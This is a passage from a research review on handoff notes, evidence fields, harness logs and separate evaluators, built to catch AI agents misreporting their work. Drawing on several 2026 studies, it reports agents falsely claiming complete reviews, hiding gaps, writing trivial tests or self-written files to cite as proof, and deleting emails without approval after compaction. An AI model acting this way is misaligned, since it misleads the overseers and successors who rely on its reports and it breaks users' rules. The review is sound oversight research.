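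In a similar example from financial reports, *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked agents how many shares a group of investment firms held in a company. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing, but that was one firm's holding. The group held 2,854,645. Across the three agents tested, between 67.5% and 81.8% of failing claims had a correctly copied or calculated number with the wrong meaning. The questions contained deliberate traps, so other tasks may produce fewer of these errors. The remedy is to store what the evidence refers to, which for a test result means the program version, the environment and the files under test.

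Narrative can also get into evidence fields. If the agent fills in "test result" itself, it may write "pass, confirmed by reading the code", and the field's label makes a guess look like a test result. Pointers to log entries have the same problem, because the log includes the agent's own messages, and an earlier "tests pass" message is still a self-report. An agent can also write that sentence to a file, open the file and cite the result of the tool call. To prevent this, the harness should accept only certain kinds of log entry as evidence for each kind of claim and should mark files that the agent wrote during the session.

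Agents can end up filling in required narrative fields by rote. An agent that must always fill in "doubts" may learn to write "none", and a successor will soon stop reading the field. A method Yu and colleagues used to build their dataset could help detect this. They removed each piece of cited evidence and tested whether the answer or its pointers changed. If nothing changed, they discarded the example because the citation was probably redundant or false. A designer could similarly give agents sessions with and without a known problem. If the "doubts" field is the same in both, it is uninformative.

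Fixed categories cause trouble when something unexpected happens. Suppose the tests pass, but the agent notices that the test database is empty. A status field that allows only "passed", "failed" and "not run" would accept "passed", which is accurate but misleading. The form needs an open field near the top for anything that could change how a reader interprets the other entries. The field should be optional, or agents will fill it in by habit even when they have nothing to report.

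A field that requires proof can lead an agent to manufacture some, for example by writing a trivial test that passes. Allowing "not checked" as a normal answer reduces this pressure, as long as the people or programs scoring the agent don't treat it as a failure. If the agent wrote the test during the session, rather than using one the developer chose in advance, the field should show this so that the reader knows to look at the test.

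### Asking the agent directly

A program cannot fill in every gap, so a designer may also want to ask the agent specific questions before it finishes. The evidence that this helps is suggestive but thin. In one simulation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a model disclosed an unauthorised intervention only after someone asked about it directly. In another simulation, from *Trilemma* (2026), a colleague's yes-or-no question was one of several things that prompted agents to disclose information, but that information was about an employee's private preferences, not the agents' own work.

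Yang and colleagues found many real cases in which an agent admitted a misreport after a user challenged it. They selected those cases because the agent had admitted the misreport, so the number of cases does not measure how often a challenge works. Resolving these problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded work by the agent.

The general request in the OverclaimBench prompts did not prevent misleading reports. A narrower question might work better because it is harder to answer vaguely. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks, include the question at random, and compare what the agents disclosed. They would also need to count false answers, because an agent may lie when asked directly.

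The harness should use the log and the files to answer the questions it can, such as how many callers remain, and ask the agent only about what a program can't determine. In the constructed example, the harness could ask, "You removed the cached version of `get_user` in call 44. Why, and what did you observe?" The agent might describe the logout failure or admit that it was guessing. If it claims to have seen logout fail, the harness can search the log for that attempt. The harness could not have done this if the agent had left the removal out of its note.

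## Using different models to write and read the notes

In most of the designs described so far, the working agent writes the narrative part of the note, and another session of the same model reads it. A designer can give either job to a different model. If the working agent leaves the removal of the cached function out of its note, for example, a different writer working from the log would probably still find it.

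### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the writer knows | What it gains by a flattering account | Errors that writer and reader may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working agent writes, its own next session reads | Its actions, reasons and doubts, as far as its context still holds them | A better score, if training rewarded the look of finished work | Most habits and blind spots of the one model |
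| Second model writes from the log | Logged actions and results, and only the reasons the agent put into words | Little, unless one score covers both models | Anything missing from the log |
| Working agent writes, different model reads and questions | The same as in the first arrangement | The same, though a question may expose it | Habits common to both models' training |
| Second model writes from the log, third model reads and questions | Logged actions and results, and any stated reasons | Little, unless one score covers all three | Gaps in the log, and habits common to the models' training |

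The gains in the third column come from any training that rewarded reports of success. A second model has less incentive to overrate another model's work, but only if its own score doesn't depend on that work looking finished.

In the constructed session, a second model reading the 60 tool calls should find eight edited callers and no test run. It would also find the edit that removed the cached function, but no reason for it, because the agent mentioned the logout problem only in its note. If the form requires a reason, the second model may supply a plausible guess, such as simplifying the code, which a successor could easily mistake for the agent's own reason. A model that questions the working agent's note would keep the remark about logout and could ask which command ran the tests. With both roles separated, the facts would probably be right, but neither model would have the remark about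 logout.

Using a different model to read the notes changes both the conversation the reader has seen and the training behind it. A fresh session of the same model changes only the conversation. Because a fresh session is also easier to set up, it matters which of the two changes limits misreporting.

### Judging work from inside the conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code patches and outgoing emails. They presented each action both in the model's own earlier turn and in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own.

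For code patches, the researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model rated a patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated a patch from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The score dropped mainly because the model overrated patches that didn't work. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code.

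The bias was strongest when the model had just generated the action itself. Telling a model that it had written the action was not enough to produce the bias, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it. An agent writing its final report is also judging actions it has just generated, since all its work is in its own earlier turns. A new session of the same model starts without those turns and may judge the work better.

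Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for single statements in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. They then presented the identical text as a user's message, a tool result or an entry in a memory block. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to name and reject the error. Llama-3.3-70B never named and rejected arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but it did so in 87% of cases when the same error was presented as a memory entry.

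A handoff note usually reaches the next session as a file or a memory entry, so this result favours even the simplest arrangement. But the harness can easily remove this advantage. When Chen and colleagues told one model to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the share of false claims it adopted rose from 3.3% to 70%. Designers should avoid presenting notes to the next session as established fact.

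Final answers barely improved, because models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong one. In a handoff note, not mentioning an error is a problem because the error stays in the file for the next session. The models could recompute 5 × 16 from the text alone, but nobody can check "tests pass" that way. Each test had only 30 problems, and models that already caught most of their errors gained little, so newer models may benefit less.

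Tests with inserted errors probably also exaggerate how often models miss their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that 14 models without extended reasoning missed 64.5% of inserted errors when the errors appeared as their own, although they could correct the same errors from a user. For errors the models had made themselves, the study could establish only that they had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8%.

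### Do models protect their own text?

A model that can no longer see the conversation might still favour its own writing, because it recognises the style or shares the assumptions behind it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checking answers to questions about medical images preferred their own answers to other models', and on average this preference was stronger when the answer was wrong. The same bias would be a problem for a model reading its own notes, because it most needs to be suspicious when a note is false.

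In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no such effect in a different task. They had four models write drafts under rules that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. For each of 85 drafts that broke a rule, they produced an edit that the program confirmed had fixed it. The model that wrote the draft, still in its original conversation, and a model from another family, in a new conversation, each decided whether to accept the edit.

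Author models rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so Guey and Bougault detected no defensiveness, although they do not exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. When author models rejected a fix, they nearly always pointed to a supposed flaw in it. They simply preferred the original in only one of 39 cases.

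The outside models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they judged, while the rates for models judging their own drafts ranged from 13.7% to 17.5%. In this experiment, the choice of outside reviewer seems to have mattered more than whether the reviewer had written the draft. The researchers chose fairly weak models because stronger ones break too few of the rules.

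The two groups of findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge work unaided, while Guey and Bougault gave them a specific correction. An agent may be bad at noticing that its note is wrong and still fix it readily when the harness lists the four callers it missed. If so, a designer could show the working agent the conflict between its note and the log before its session ends, and get a corrected note from the only writer with access to the reasons for the work. Neither study tested this.

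### Whether a different model finds different errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by fresh sessions of the same model with reviews by other models. The reviews covered 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly higher than a fresh session of Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored no higher than Claude.

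Claude and GPT-5.4, the two stronger reviewers, found partly different errors. Of the errors that at least one of them found, both found only 41%. One review by each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing models.

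Different models probably share some faults. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one behind LEDGER), who analysed more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If developers all reward convincing reports, models from different companies may also share a tolerance for them.

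In Song's study, an agent ran Claude's 360 reviews, and its main session transcribed the results into files without keeping the reviewers' raw output. For one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song could not confirm that they came from a reviewer and excluded the run. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper on the same data, had reported that Claude reviewed better in a fresh session than in the original one. Without the excluded run, the gain shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer significant. The other Claude files remain unverified, which also weakens the comparisons with other models.

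### A note written from the log by another model

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) introduces HSC-Bench, which has 1,039 tasks in which a model takes over work that GPT-5 began. In 300 of them, the receiving model has to identify the code relevant to an unresolved software issue. The other 739 are synthetic tasks that test whether the model respects earlier decisions, takes account of new facts and avoids repeating finished actions.

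A third model, GPT-4.1, read the history and wrote a structured record of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. Six models then continued from either this record or an equally long excerpt from the end of the original transcript. The code score is an F1 for the lines each model identified. The last two columns show the share of the 739 tasks in which the model met every requirement.

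| Receiving model | Code score, transcript | Code score, record | All requirements met, transcript | All requirements met, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.075 | 0.229 | 44.7% | 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.121 | 0.263 | 41.1% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.033 | 0.189 | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.089 | 0.250 | 36.7% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.147 | 0.261 | 30.7% | 42.9% |
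| Kimi K2 | 0.031 | 0.192 | 27.5% | 36.5% |

The best model for reading the record depended on the type of task. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was nearly the best at finding code from the record but second to last at continuing the work, which GPT-5.4 did best. The record also helped different models on different tasks. It improved results on 536 of the 739 continuation tasks for at least one model, but on only 48 for all six. Testing a note format with one model therefore reveals fairly little about how another will use it.

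The gains in the last column are fragile. When Li and colleagues also required the model to report an order's status correctly, the record did worse than the transcript for five of the six models, although the difference was statistically clear only for Qwen.

The outside writer's prose summaries worked less well than its structured records. Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue from narrative summaries by GPT-4.1, and it met every requirement in 42.8% of tasks, slightly fewer than with the recent transcript. The length limit cut some summaries short, but that explains only part of the gap between prose and record. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a stronger writer might do better. HSC-Bench also doesn't test GPT-5 with handoff notes it wrote itself, so it doesn't show whether the notes were worse because the outside writer hadn't done the work.

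A false record can also mislead a model that takes over from a different one. In the grid experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, every successor took over from another model, and successors did worse when the history had been rewritten to look correct. Their unfamiliarity with the work did not lead them to check it.

### Dividing the work among subagents

In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues tested whether a main agent provides a second check when it hands out the reading and then writes the report. They used six models, the same five review tasks and 1,200 further runs. In half of the runs, the prompt required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review and combine their findings itself, while in the other half it forbade subagents. The instructions were otherwise identical.

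Delegation improved the reviews. On average, the share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. When reviews remained incomplete, the reports on them were no more honest than without delegation. "Misleading" again covers false claims of a complete review and undisclosed gaps. Each model had 100 runs per condition.

| Model | Incomplete, subagents forbidden | Of these, misleading | Incomplete, subagents required | Of these, misleading |
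|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 45 (60.8%) | 57 | 48 (84.2%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 21 (75.0%) | 6 | 5 (83.3%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | 37 (64.9%) | 22 | 22 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 61 | 58 (95.1%) | 22 | 20 (90.9%) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 75 | 70 (93.3%) | 64 | 64 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 47 | 45 (95.7%) | 24 | 24 (100%) |
| All six | 342 | 276 (80.7%) | 195 | 183 (93.8%) |

With delegation, 83% to 100% of each model's incomplete reviews did not disclose the gap. A user would still have received fewer misleading reports, 183 instead of 276 in 600 runs, because more reviews were complete. Reports that admitted a gap also fell, from 66 to 12. Explicit false claims of a complete review fell from 207 to 98, but reports that omitted the gap without making such a claim rose from 69 to 85, so checking for false sentences would have caught a smaller share of the misleading reports.

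The higher percentages don't prove that delegation makes an agent less candid about the same review. Delegation also changed which reviews stayed incomplete, and the reviews it allowed to be completed may have been those whose gaps an agent would otherwise have admitted. The main agent may also not have known that its subagents had skipped anything, because it knew only what they had told it. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

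The experiment separated roles within one vendor's tool and did not use an independent model. A main agent also doesn't check a subagent's report just by passing it on, though a user may think that both agents have confirmed it.

Some agents did better when they chose for themselves whether to delegate. In one infrastructure review from the main experiment, Claude Fable 5 reported which parts of the code it had read directly and which a subagent had read. It also reported that it had verified the subagent's major findings before including them. A note format could include the same distinction by labeling each finding as observed, relayed, or relayed and rechecked. The harness can fill in most of these labels from the logs of the main agent and its subagents.

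### A separate evaluator

Anthropic separated the roles more strictly in its application-building system, where an evaluator agent scores what a generator agent has built. It did this because agents asked to assess their own work tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre, and the problem was worst for design.

The two agents agreed on the criteria in writing before each stage. One stage, a level editor for a video game, had 27 criteria. The generator assessed its own work before handing it over, but the evaluator did not depend on that assessment because it could try each feature itself.

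Separating the evaluator from the generator was not enough to make it strict. Anthropic notes that the evaluator was still a language model and tended to judge other models' output generously. An engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Anthropic found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The evaluator still missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

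In one comparison, the full system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. It produced a working game, while the single agent's game did not respond to the player. This was one pair of runs, and the full system also included a planning agent that expanded the request, so the differences in quality and cost can't be attributed to the evaluator alone. When Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, it reduced the evaluator to one pass at the end, and found that even this was unnecessary overhead for tasks the newer model could handle reliably alone. Both roles used Claude throughout, so any benefit came from separate contexts, separate instructions and access to the application rather than from different training.

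### What the reader can open

A model that reads only the note can find contradictions, missing totals and vague verbs. Given "All callers updated; tests pass", it could ask how many callers there were and which tests ran, but it couldn't discover that no tests ran. A different model reading only the note has different habits but no additional evidence, and if it approves the note, a later reader may give that approval more weight than it deserves.

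A reader with access to the log can search it for the test command, and one with access to the code as well can search for the remaining callers, but neither is certain to do so. Successors in Pakhomov and colleagues' second experiment could query the database, but many still relied on a false report of success. The lenient judge model in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study also had logged actions to compare with each claim. It is safer to make the reader cite a log entry for each claim it accepts, or to have the harness run the obvious checks before the reader starts.

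In HSC-Bench, GPT-5.4 did better with the complete history than with any shorter version, but still met every requirement in only 57.9% of tasks. When Li and colleagues supplied the correct current state directly, the figure rose to 85.3%, so much of the remaining difficulty was in working out what was now true from a long history. A reader probably does best with a short record and the ability to look up the entries behind it.

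No log contains a reason that the agent never wrote down. A questioning model has to ask for it while the working agent's session is still open, because a later session of the same model has only the note to go on and may invent an answer as easily as a different model would.

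## Keeping notes short without losing the work behind them

The constructed session took 60 tool calls, and the agent's note about it has 13 words. A developer about to merge a change will read 13 words, but probably not 60 commands and their output. A successor agent could read them all, but they would take up context window space it needs for the task. Most records therefore need a short text as well as the log, and a designer has to decide what the text includes and how a reader gets from it to the details.

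### What free text adds and what it drops

A free-text note can explain what the agent was trying to achieve, which approaches it rejected without trying, and what it was unsure about. It also highlights what matters. The removal of the cached function is no more prominent in the log than a directory listing, but the note includes it as one of three things worth knowing. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that resumed work from summaries. They conclude that when the edited code survives, the summary mainly needs to supply earlier decisions, rejected alternatives and unresolved next steps, because a successor can't recover those from the code.

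Short notes leave out detail, as the omission rates of ordinary reports show. According to *CompactionRL* (2026), omitting a single file path, error message, failed command or partial solution can make an agent's later actions ineffective. A short note can also leave unclear how strong the evidence was, since "it broke logout" could describe either an error the agent saw or a guess.

### How much a successor gains from notes

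In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much working without this information hinders a successor. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests that check whether a fix works. An agent running the model Qwen3.6-27B began each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after the first test or other validation result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed validation. Only 31 tasks reached the third point, for a total of 181 handoff points.

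At each point, successors started from identical files but received different information about the earlier work. Some got only the files and the original task. Others also got the raw trace (the complete event log up to the interruption) or a free-text summary that the predecessor's model wrote from that log. The rest got structured notes, with some fields filled in by a program and others by the model. Three successor models (Qwen again, Gemma and Devstral) each ran all four conditions at all 181 points, for a total of 2,172 runs.

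In the results below, an event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool. A token is a word or part of a word, and the token count covers everything the harness sent to the model during the run. Both columns give medians.

| Successor | Information received | Solved | Events | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1,630,000 |
| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
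| Qwen | Free summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |
| Gemma | Files only | 42.5% | 49 | 738,000 |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 300,000 |
| Gemma | Free summary | 44.2% | 33 | 319,000 |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 317,000 |
| Devstral | Files only | 34.3% | 175 | 3,940,000 |
| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1,660,000 |
| Devstral | Free summary | 43.6% | 123 | 2,300,000 |
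| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2,300,000 |

Any account of the predecessor's session consistently reduced the next agent's work, cutting events by 20–59% and tokens by 42–63%. Solved rates rose less, and the increase from notes was statistically significant only for Devstral. KC and Budathoki ran each combination only once, but they found similar savings in events when they repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times.

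Much of Devstral's improvement came from preserving fixes its predecessor had made. The predecessor had already fixed the issue at 61 of the 181 points, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the fix. Devstral solved 17 more cases with free summaries than with files only, and 13 of those were at these points. Where the issue was still unsolved, free summaries raised Devstral's success rate only from 13.6% to 16.4%, and Gemma's fell from 17.3% to 15.5%.

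Information about failures was especially useful. When the predecessor had just reacted to a failed check, Devstral solved 19.4% of cases with the files alone and 38.7% with either the trace or the free summary. The files contained the predecessor's latest edit but didn't show what had failed or why the predecessor had made that edit.

The notes saved events with far less text than the trace. The median first prompt had 7,200 characters with files only, 9,800 with a free summary, 10,000 with structured notes and 87,000 with the trace. The summary added 2,600 characters and the structured notes 2,800, each roughly a thirtieth of the about 79,800 that the trace added. The next table compares how many events each kind of record saved relative to files only, with percentages showing each saving as a share of the trace's.

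| Successor | Saved by trace | Saved by free summary | Saved by structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 58 | 46 (79%) | 44 (76%) |
| Gemma | 28 | 16 (57%) | 10 (36%) |
| Devstral | 102 | 52 (51%) | 50 (49%) |

Dividing the notes into fields therefore did little harm for Qwen and Devstral, but more for Gemma. Even Gemma's difference is uncertain, because the confidence intervals for its two kinds of note overlap. For Qwen, both kinds of note led to more events than the trace but used fewer tokens in total, because the harness had to resend the long trace at every step. These totals don't include the tokens used to write the notes.

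Individual cases show what each format can miss. Qwen solved one issue only with the full trace and another only with structured notes, which identified the bug, the relevant test and the predecessor's doubts about its partial fix. In a third case it succeeded with the trace and the free summary but failed with structured notes, which didn't make clear whether the predecessor's checks had passed.

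Structured notes had a clearer advantage over prose in HSC-Bench's continuation tasks. Those tasks mostly test whether a successor gets particular facts right, such as a customer's choice or the state of an order, which fit well in fields. Repairing code may depend more on explanations that don't fit in a field.

*Handoff Debt* measured whether successors could resume work, not whether the notes were true. The prompts also told every successor to treat the notes as historical evidence and verify important claims, an instruction many harnesses don't give. The interruptions may have made the notes more candid than usual, since a predecessor stopped halfway has little reason to claim to have finished. Fewer events can even be a bad sign, because a successor that reads "tests pass" and believes it won't run the tests, whether or not the claim is true.

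### What automatic summaries lose

An agent in a long session needs to take notes before the session ends, because compaction replaces the history with a summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction cuts the number of tokens by 90–99%. An agent that continues after compaction is much like a successor taking over the work, even if it is the same model in the same session.

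Chen and colleagues measured the loss on 200 tasks in web research, software repair and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. Twelve models then each summarised the history at about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from each summary. It solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. The agent had only as many steps as the original run had left, so it might have solved more tasks with a higher limit.

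When the summary came late rather than early, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% on research tasks but rose from 64.0% to 86.1% on software tasks. An agent's research findings may exist only in the conversation, whereas its code edits stay on disk. Near the end of the software tasks, the agent succeeded 71.9% of the time with no summary.

Agents tended to repeat work until they ran out of steps when a summary left out information, and to stop too early when it presented tentative evidence as settled. The second error matters more for misreporting because it can turn an honest agent's guess into a false claim the agent never made. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect such errors from the summary alone.

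Summaries also lose the user's rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the existing program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary in a session omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt specifically asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary drew on the previous one, so an omitted rule could not return. Models differed widely: GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. A judge model counted the omissions, and it agreed closely with a person who labeled 110 of the summaries without seeing its verdicts.

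The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions from *SWE-chat*, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a summary. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A successor may be able to infer from the code what the user wanted built, but not, for example, that the user had told the agent not to touch the login page.

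An agent can break a rule because a summary of its earlier work left the rule out. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but wait for approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the next user message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in view. Salle and colleagues found no such link in their experiment, where the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary.

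Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any constraints into a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. This kept 90–95% of the constraints, compared with 1–12% for summaries by the open-weight models. Agents then chose the permitted action in 93–96% of cases, although the test used two-option questions and most of the conversations were artificial. A harness that copied each instruction word for word, with a pointer to the original message, would be safer still. If the developer in the constructed example had written "Don't remove anything without asking", the successor would have learned of the rule from such a list and seen that removing the cached function had broken it.

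Summaries can add material as well as lose it. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) used a judge model to check whether 26,881 summary entries had a source in the tools' output or the previous summary. By this check, 3.4% of exact identifiers and 67.7% of open to-dos had no source. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. Min and Chen also analysed 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the agent made its mistake by following a specific summary entry, and in 25 of those 29, the tools' output either contradicted the entry or did not support it.

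Deleting entries without a source raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But the deleted entries were correct almost as often as the others (90.6% versus 92.2%), and some were useful. One had limited a text message to newly registered recipients. Without it, one of the two models tested sent the message wrongly in two of three runs. The other model recovered the restriction from the user's instruction, which stayed in view throughout. The same filter would probably delete the remark about logout.

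### A short note with the full log behind it

A layered record keeps both the note and the log. The harness writes every event to a log outside the context window and gives each event an identifier. When the session ends or the window fills up, the harness and the agent write a short note in which each entry cites the events it is based on. The successor starts with only the note. If it needs more, it calls a tool that returns a few events around an identifier, and can then read further in either direction. Managed Agents provides `getEvents()` for this, which returns a chosen slice of the session log.

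dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA-Conversational*, describes a publicly released tool of this kind for developers who switch between coding agents such as Codex, Grok and Claude Code. Each of these keeps its own conversation log, so an agent that takes over doesn't know what the developer decided with the last one. Hooks, or a program that watches the log files, copy each visible message into one shared append-only file. From this file, the tool generates a short handoff file for new agents, a summary of the current state, and lists of decisions and open tasks. It does all this without calling a language model.

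Agents are not supposed to edit the generated files. To record a decision, an agent runs a command with the decision, the reason and the identifiers of the relevant messages. The tool locks the log so that no other agent can write to it at the same time. It then appends the decision, rebuilds the lists and checks the result. In the constructed example, the entry might record the removal of the cached function, with "it broke logout" as the reason and a pointer to the message where the agent explained it.

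A successor can then read the log in small pieces. The command `context --last 20` returns the latest 20 events, and `context --around evt_123 --window 10` returns the events near `evt_123`. A search by topic matches only the text, so a search for "logout" would miss a message about "signing out".

The evaluation is limited to 51 software tests and one case study, in which three agents used the tool while helping to develop it. The log held 570 events, 562 of them conversation messages. The agents reviewed each other's work through the log and fixed a fault in the search, which shows that the tool was usable in that project. The study neither counted errors nor compared the tool with ordinary notes.

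The tool's more basic weakness for limiting misreports is that it records messages but not tool calls, so a pointer from a decision can lead only to something an agent or user wrote. An agent closes a task by typing in evidence such as "conv-test passed", which the log can't be used to confirm. A designer could keep the short files and the reading commands but use the harness's action log as the bottom layer.

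### A token budget for the constructed example

Suppose each of the 60 calls takes 500 tokens, including its result, which is slightly more than the average step in the software tasks of *CompAct-Bench*. The full log is then 30,000 tokens long. The other figures are also rough estimates.

| What the successor reads | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Original 13-word note | 20 |
| Divided note with pointers | 350 |
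| Divided note and six log entries | 3,350 |
| Full log | 30,000 |

Five of the six entries would be call 44, which removed the cached function, plus the two calls before it and the two after. None of the five contains a failed logout, so the successor would learn that the agent's reason may be untested. The sixth would be one of the eight caller edits, which the successor could use as a model for the four edits that remain. The successor would not need to look for a test result, because it would already know from the note that the session contained no test command.

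An agent that reads the note and six entries would read about a ninth as much text as one that reads the full log. The difference grows over a session because the harness usually resends the whole context at each step. Over 40 steps, the full log would add 1.2 million tokens, while the note and six entries would add 134,000. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, but the log would still take up room in the context window.

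How much this saves depends on the kind of work. In the office tasks of *CompAct-Bench*, each step averaged about 2,100 tokens. At that rate, the full log would be 126,000 tokens and the six entries 12,600, but the note could stay the same length.

### If nobody opens the log

The lower layer helps a successor only if the successor opens it, and there is reason to doubt that it will. In OverclaimBench, agents left files unread in about two-thirds of runs, even though reviewing those files was the task. A successor that is only allowed to consult a log, not assigned to, is unlikely to be more thorough.

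Salle and colleagues tested something close to a layered record. Before each summary, the harness saved the complete history to a file, and the summary included the file's location. The agents did no better on any of three benchmarks than with the summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agents may have ignored the file, or may not have needed it because most of the important information was already in the project's own files. The experiment also used a single large file, which is harder to search than a log with a pointer from each entry in the note.

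Evidence fields in the note reduce the need to open the log. When the successor needs information that the fields don't cover, the harness could show it the relevant log entry. For example, if the successor starts to edit `users.py`, the harness could show it call 44 and the remark about logout before applying the edit. This would work only if the log records which files each call changed.

A successor that sees an entry may not act on it. In 19 of the HSC-Bench tasks, the record showed that a customer's address had already been updated. Li and colleagues found that successors repeated the update in two of 114 runs. That rate is low, but for a payment or a deletion, having the harness block the repeated action would be safer than relying on the successor to read the record.

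A log can be useful even if no successor agent opens it, because the harness and any checking program can read it every time. If logout breaks a month later, a developer can also use the session's log to find the change that caused it.

Opening a log entry is a tool call, so the harness can count how often successors do it. A count near zero could mean either that the notes were good enough or that successors believed false ones.

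## Choosing a design and testing it

The table below applies each design to the constructed session, in which the agent updated 8 of 12 callers, ran no tests and removed the cached function because it broke logout. A "rewrite" is when a later session tries to replace the record with "12 of 12 callers updated, tests passed". The token counts are rough and assume, as before, that the full log takes 30,000 tokens.

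| Design | Exposes the four missed callers | Exposes the missing test run | Keeps the logout reason | Survives a rewrite | Tokens the successor reads | Effort to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original free-text note | No | No | Yes | No | 20 | None |
| Same note in an append-only store | No | No | Yes | Yes, the old text remains | 40 | Low |
| Same note with a hash chain and outside witness | No | No | Yes | No, but a reader can detect the change | 20 | High |
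| Harness log outside the agent's environment | Only to a reader who knows the total | Yes | No | Yes | 30,000 | Low |
| Task list with status set by a program | Yes, if the program searches for callers | Yes | No | Yes, if the agent can't edit the list | 100 | Medium |
| Note divided into evidence and narrative | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 350 | Medium |
| Note written from the log by a second model | Probably | Probably | No | No | 350, plus 30,000 for the writer | Medium |
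| Original note revised after a second model's questions | Probably, if the questioner can search the code | Probably | Yes | No | 100, plus up to 30,000 for the questioner | Medium |
| Divided note with pointers to a protected log, both append-only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 350 to 3,350 | High |

An append-only store and a hash chain are worth adding only after the note contains something better than "tests pass".

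The divided note exposes both problems only if the program's searches work. A search for `get_user` would miss a caller that used another name for the function, so someone who knows the project should try the searches on a few past sessions first.

### What trials of record formats have found

No published trial seems to have compared these designs on the same long sessions while measuring both false claims and how well a successor did. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on agent traces and found no benchmark that covers the complete chain of provenance. A few narrower experiments have varied the format of a report, or the rules for accepting it, and measured whether the report was true.

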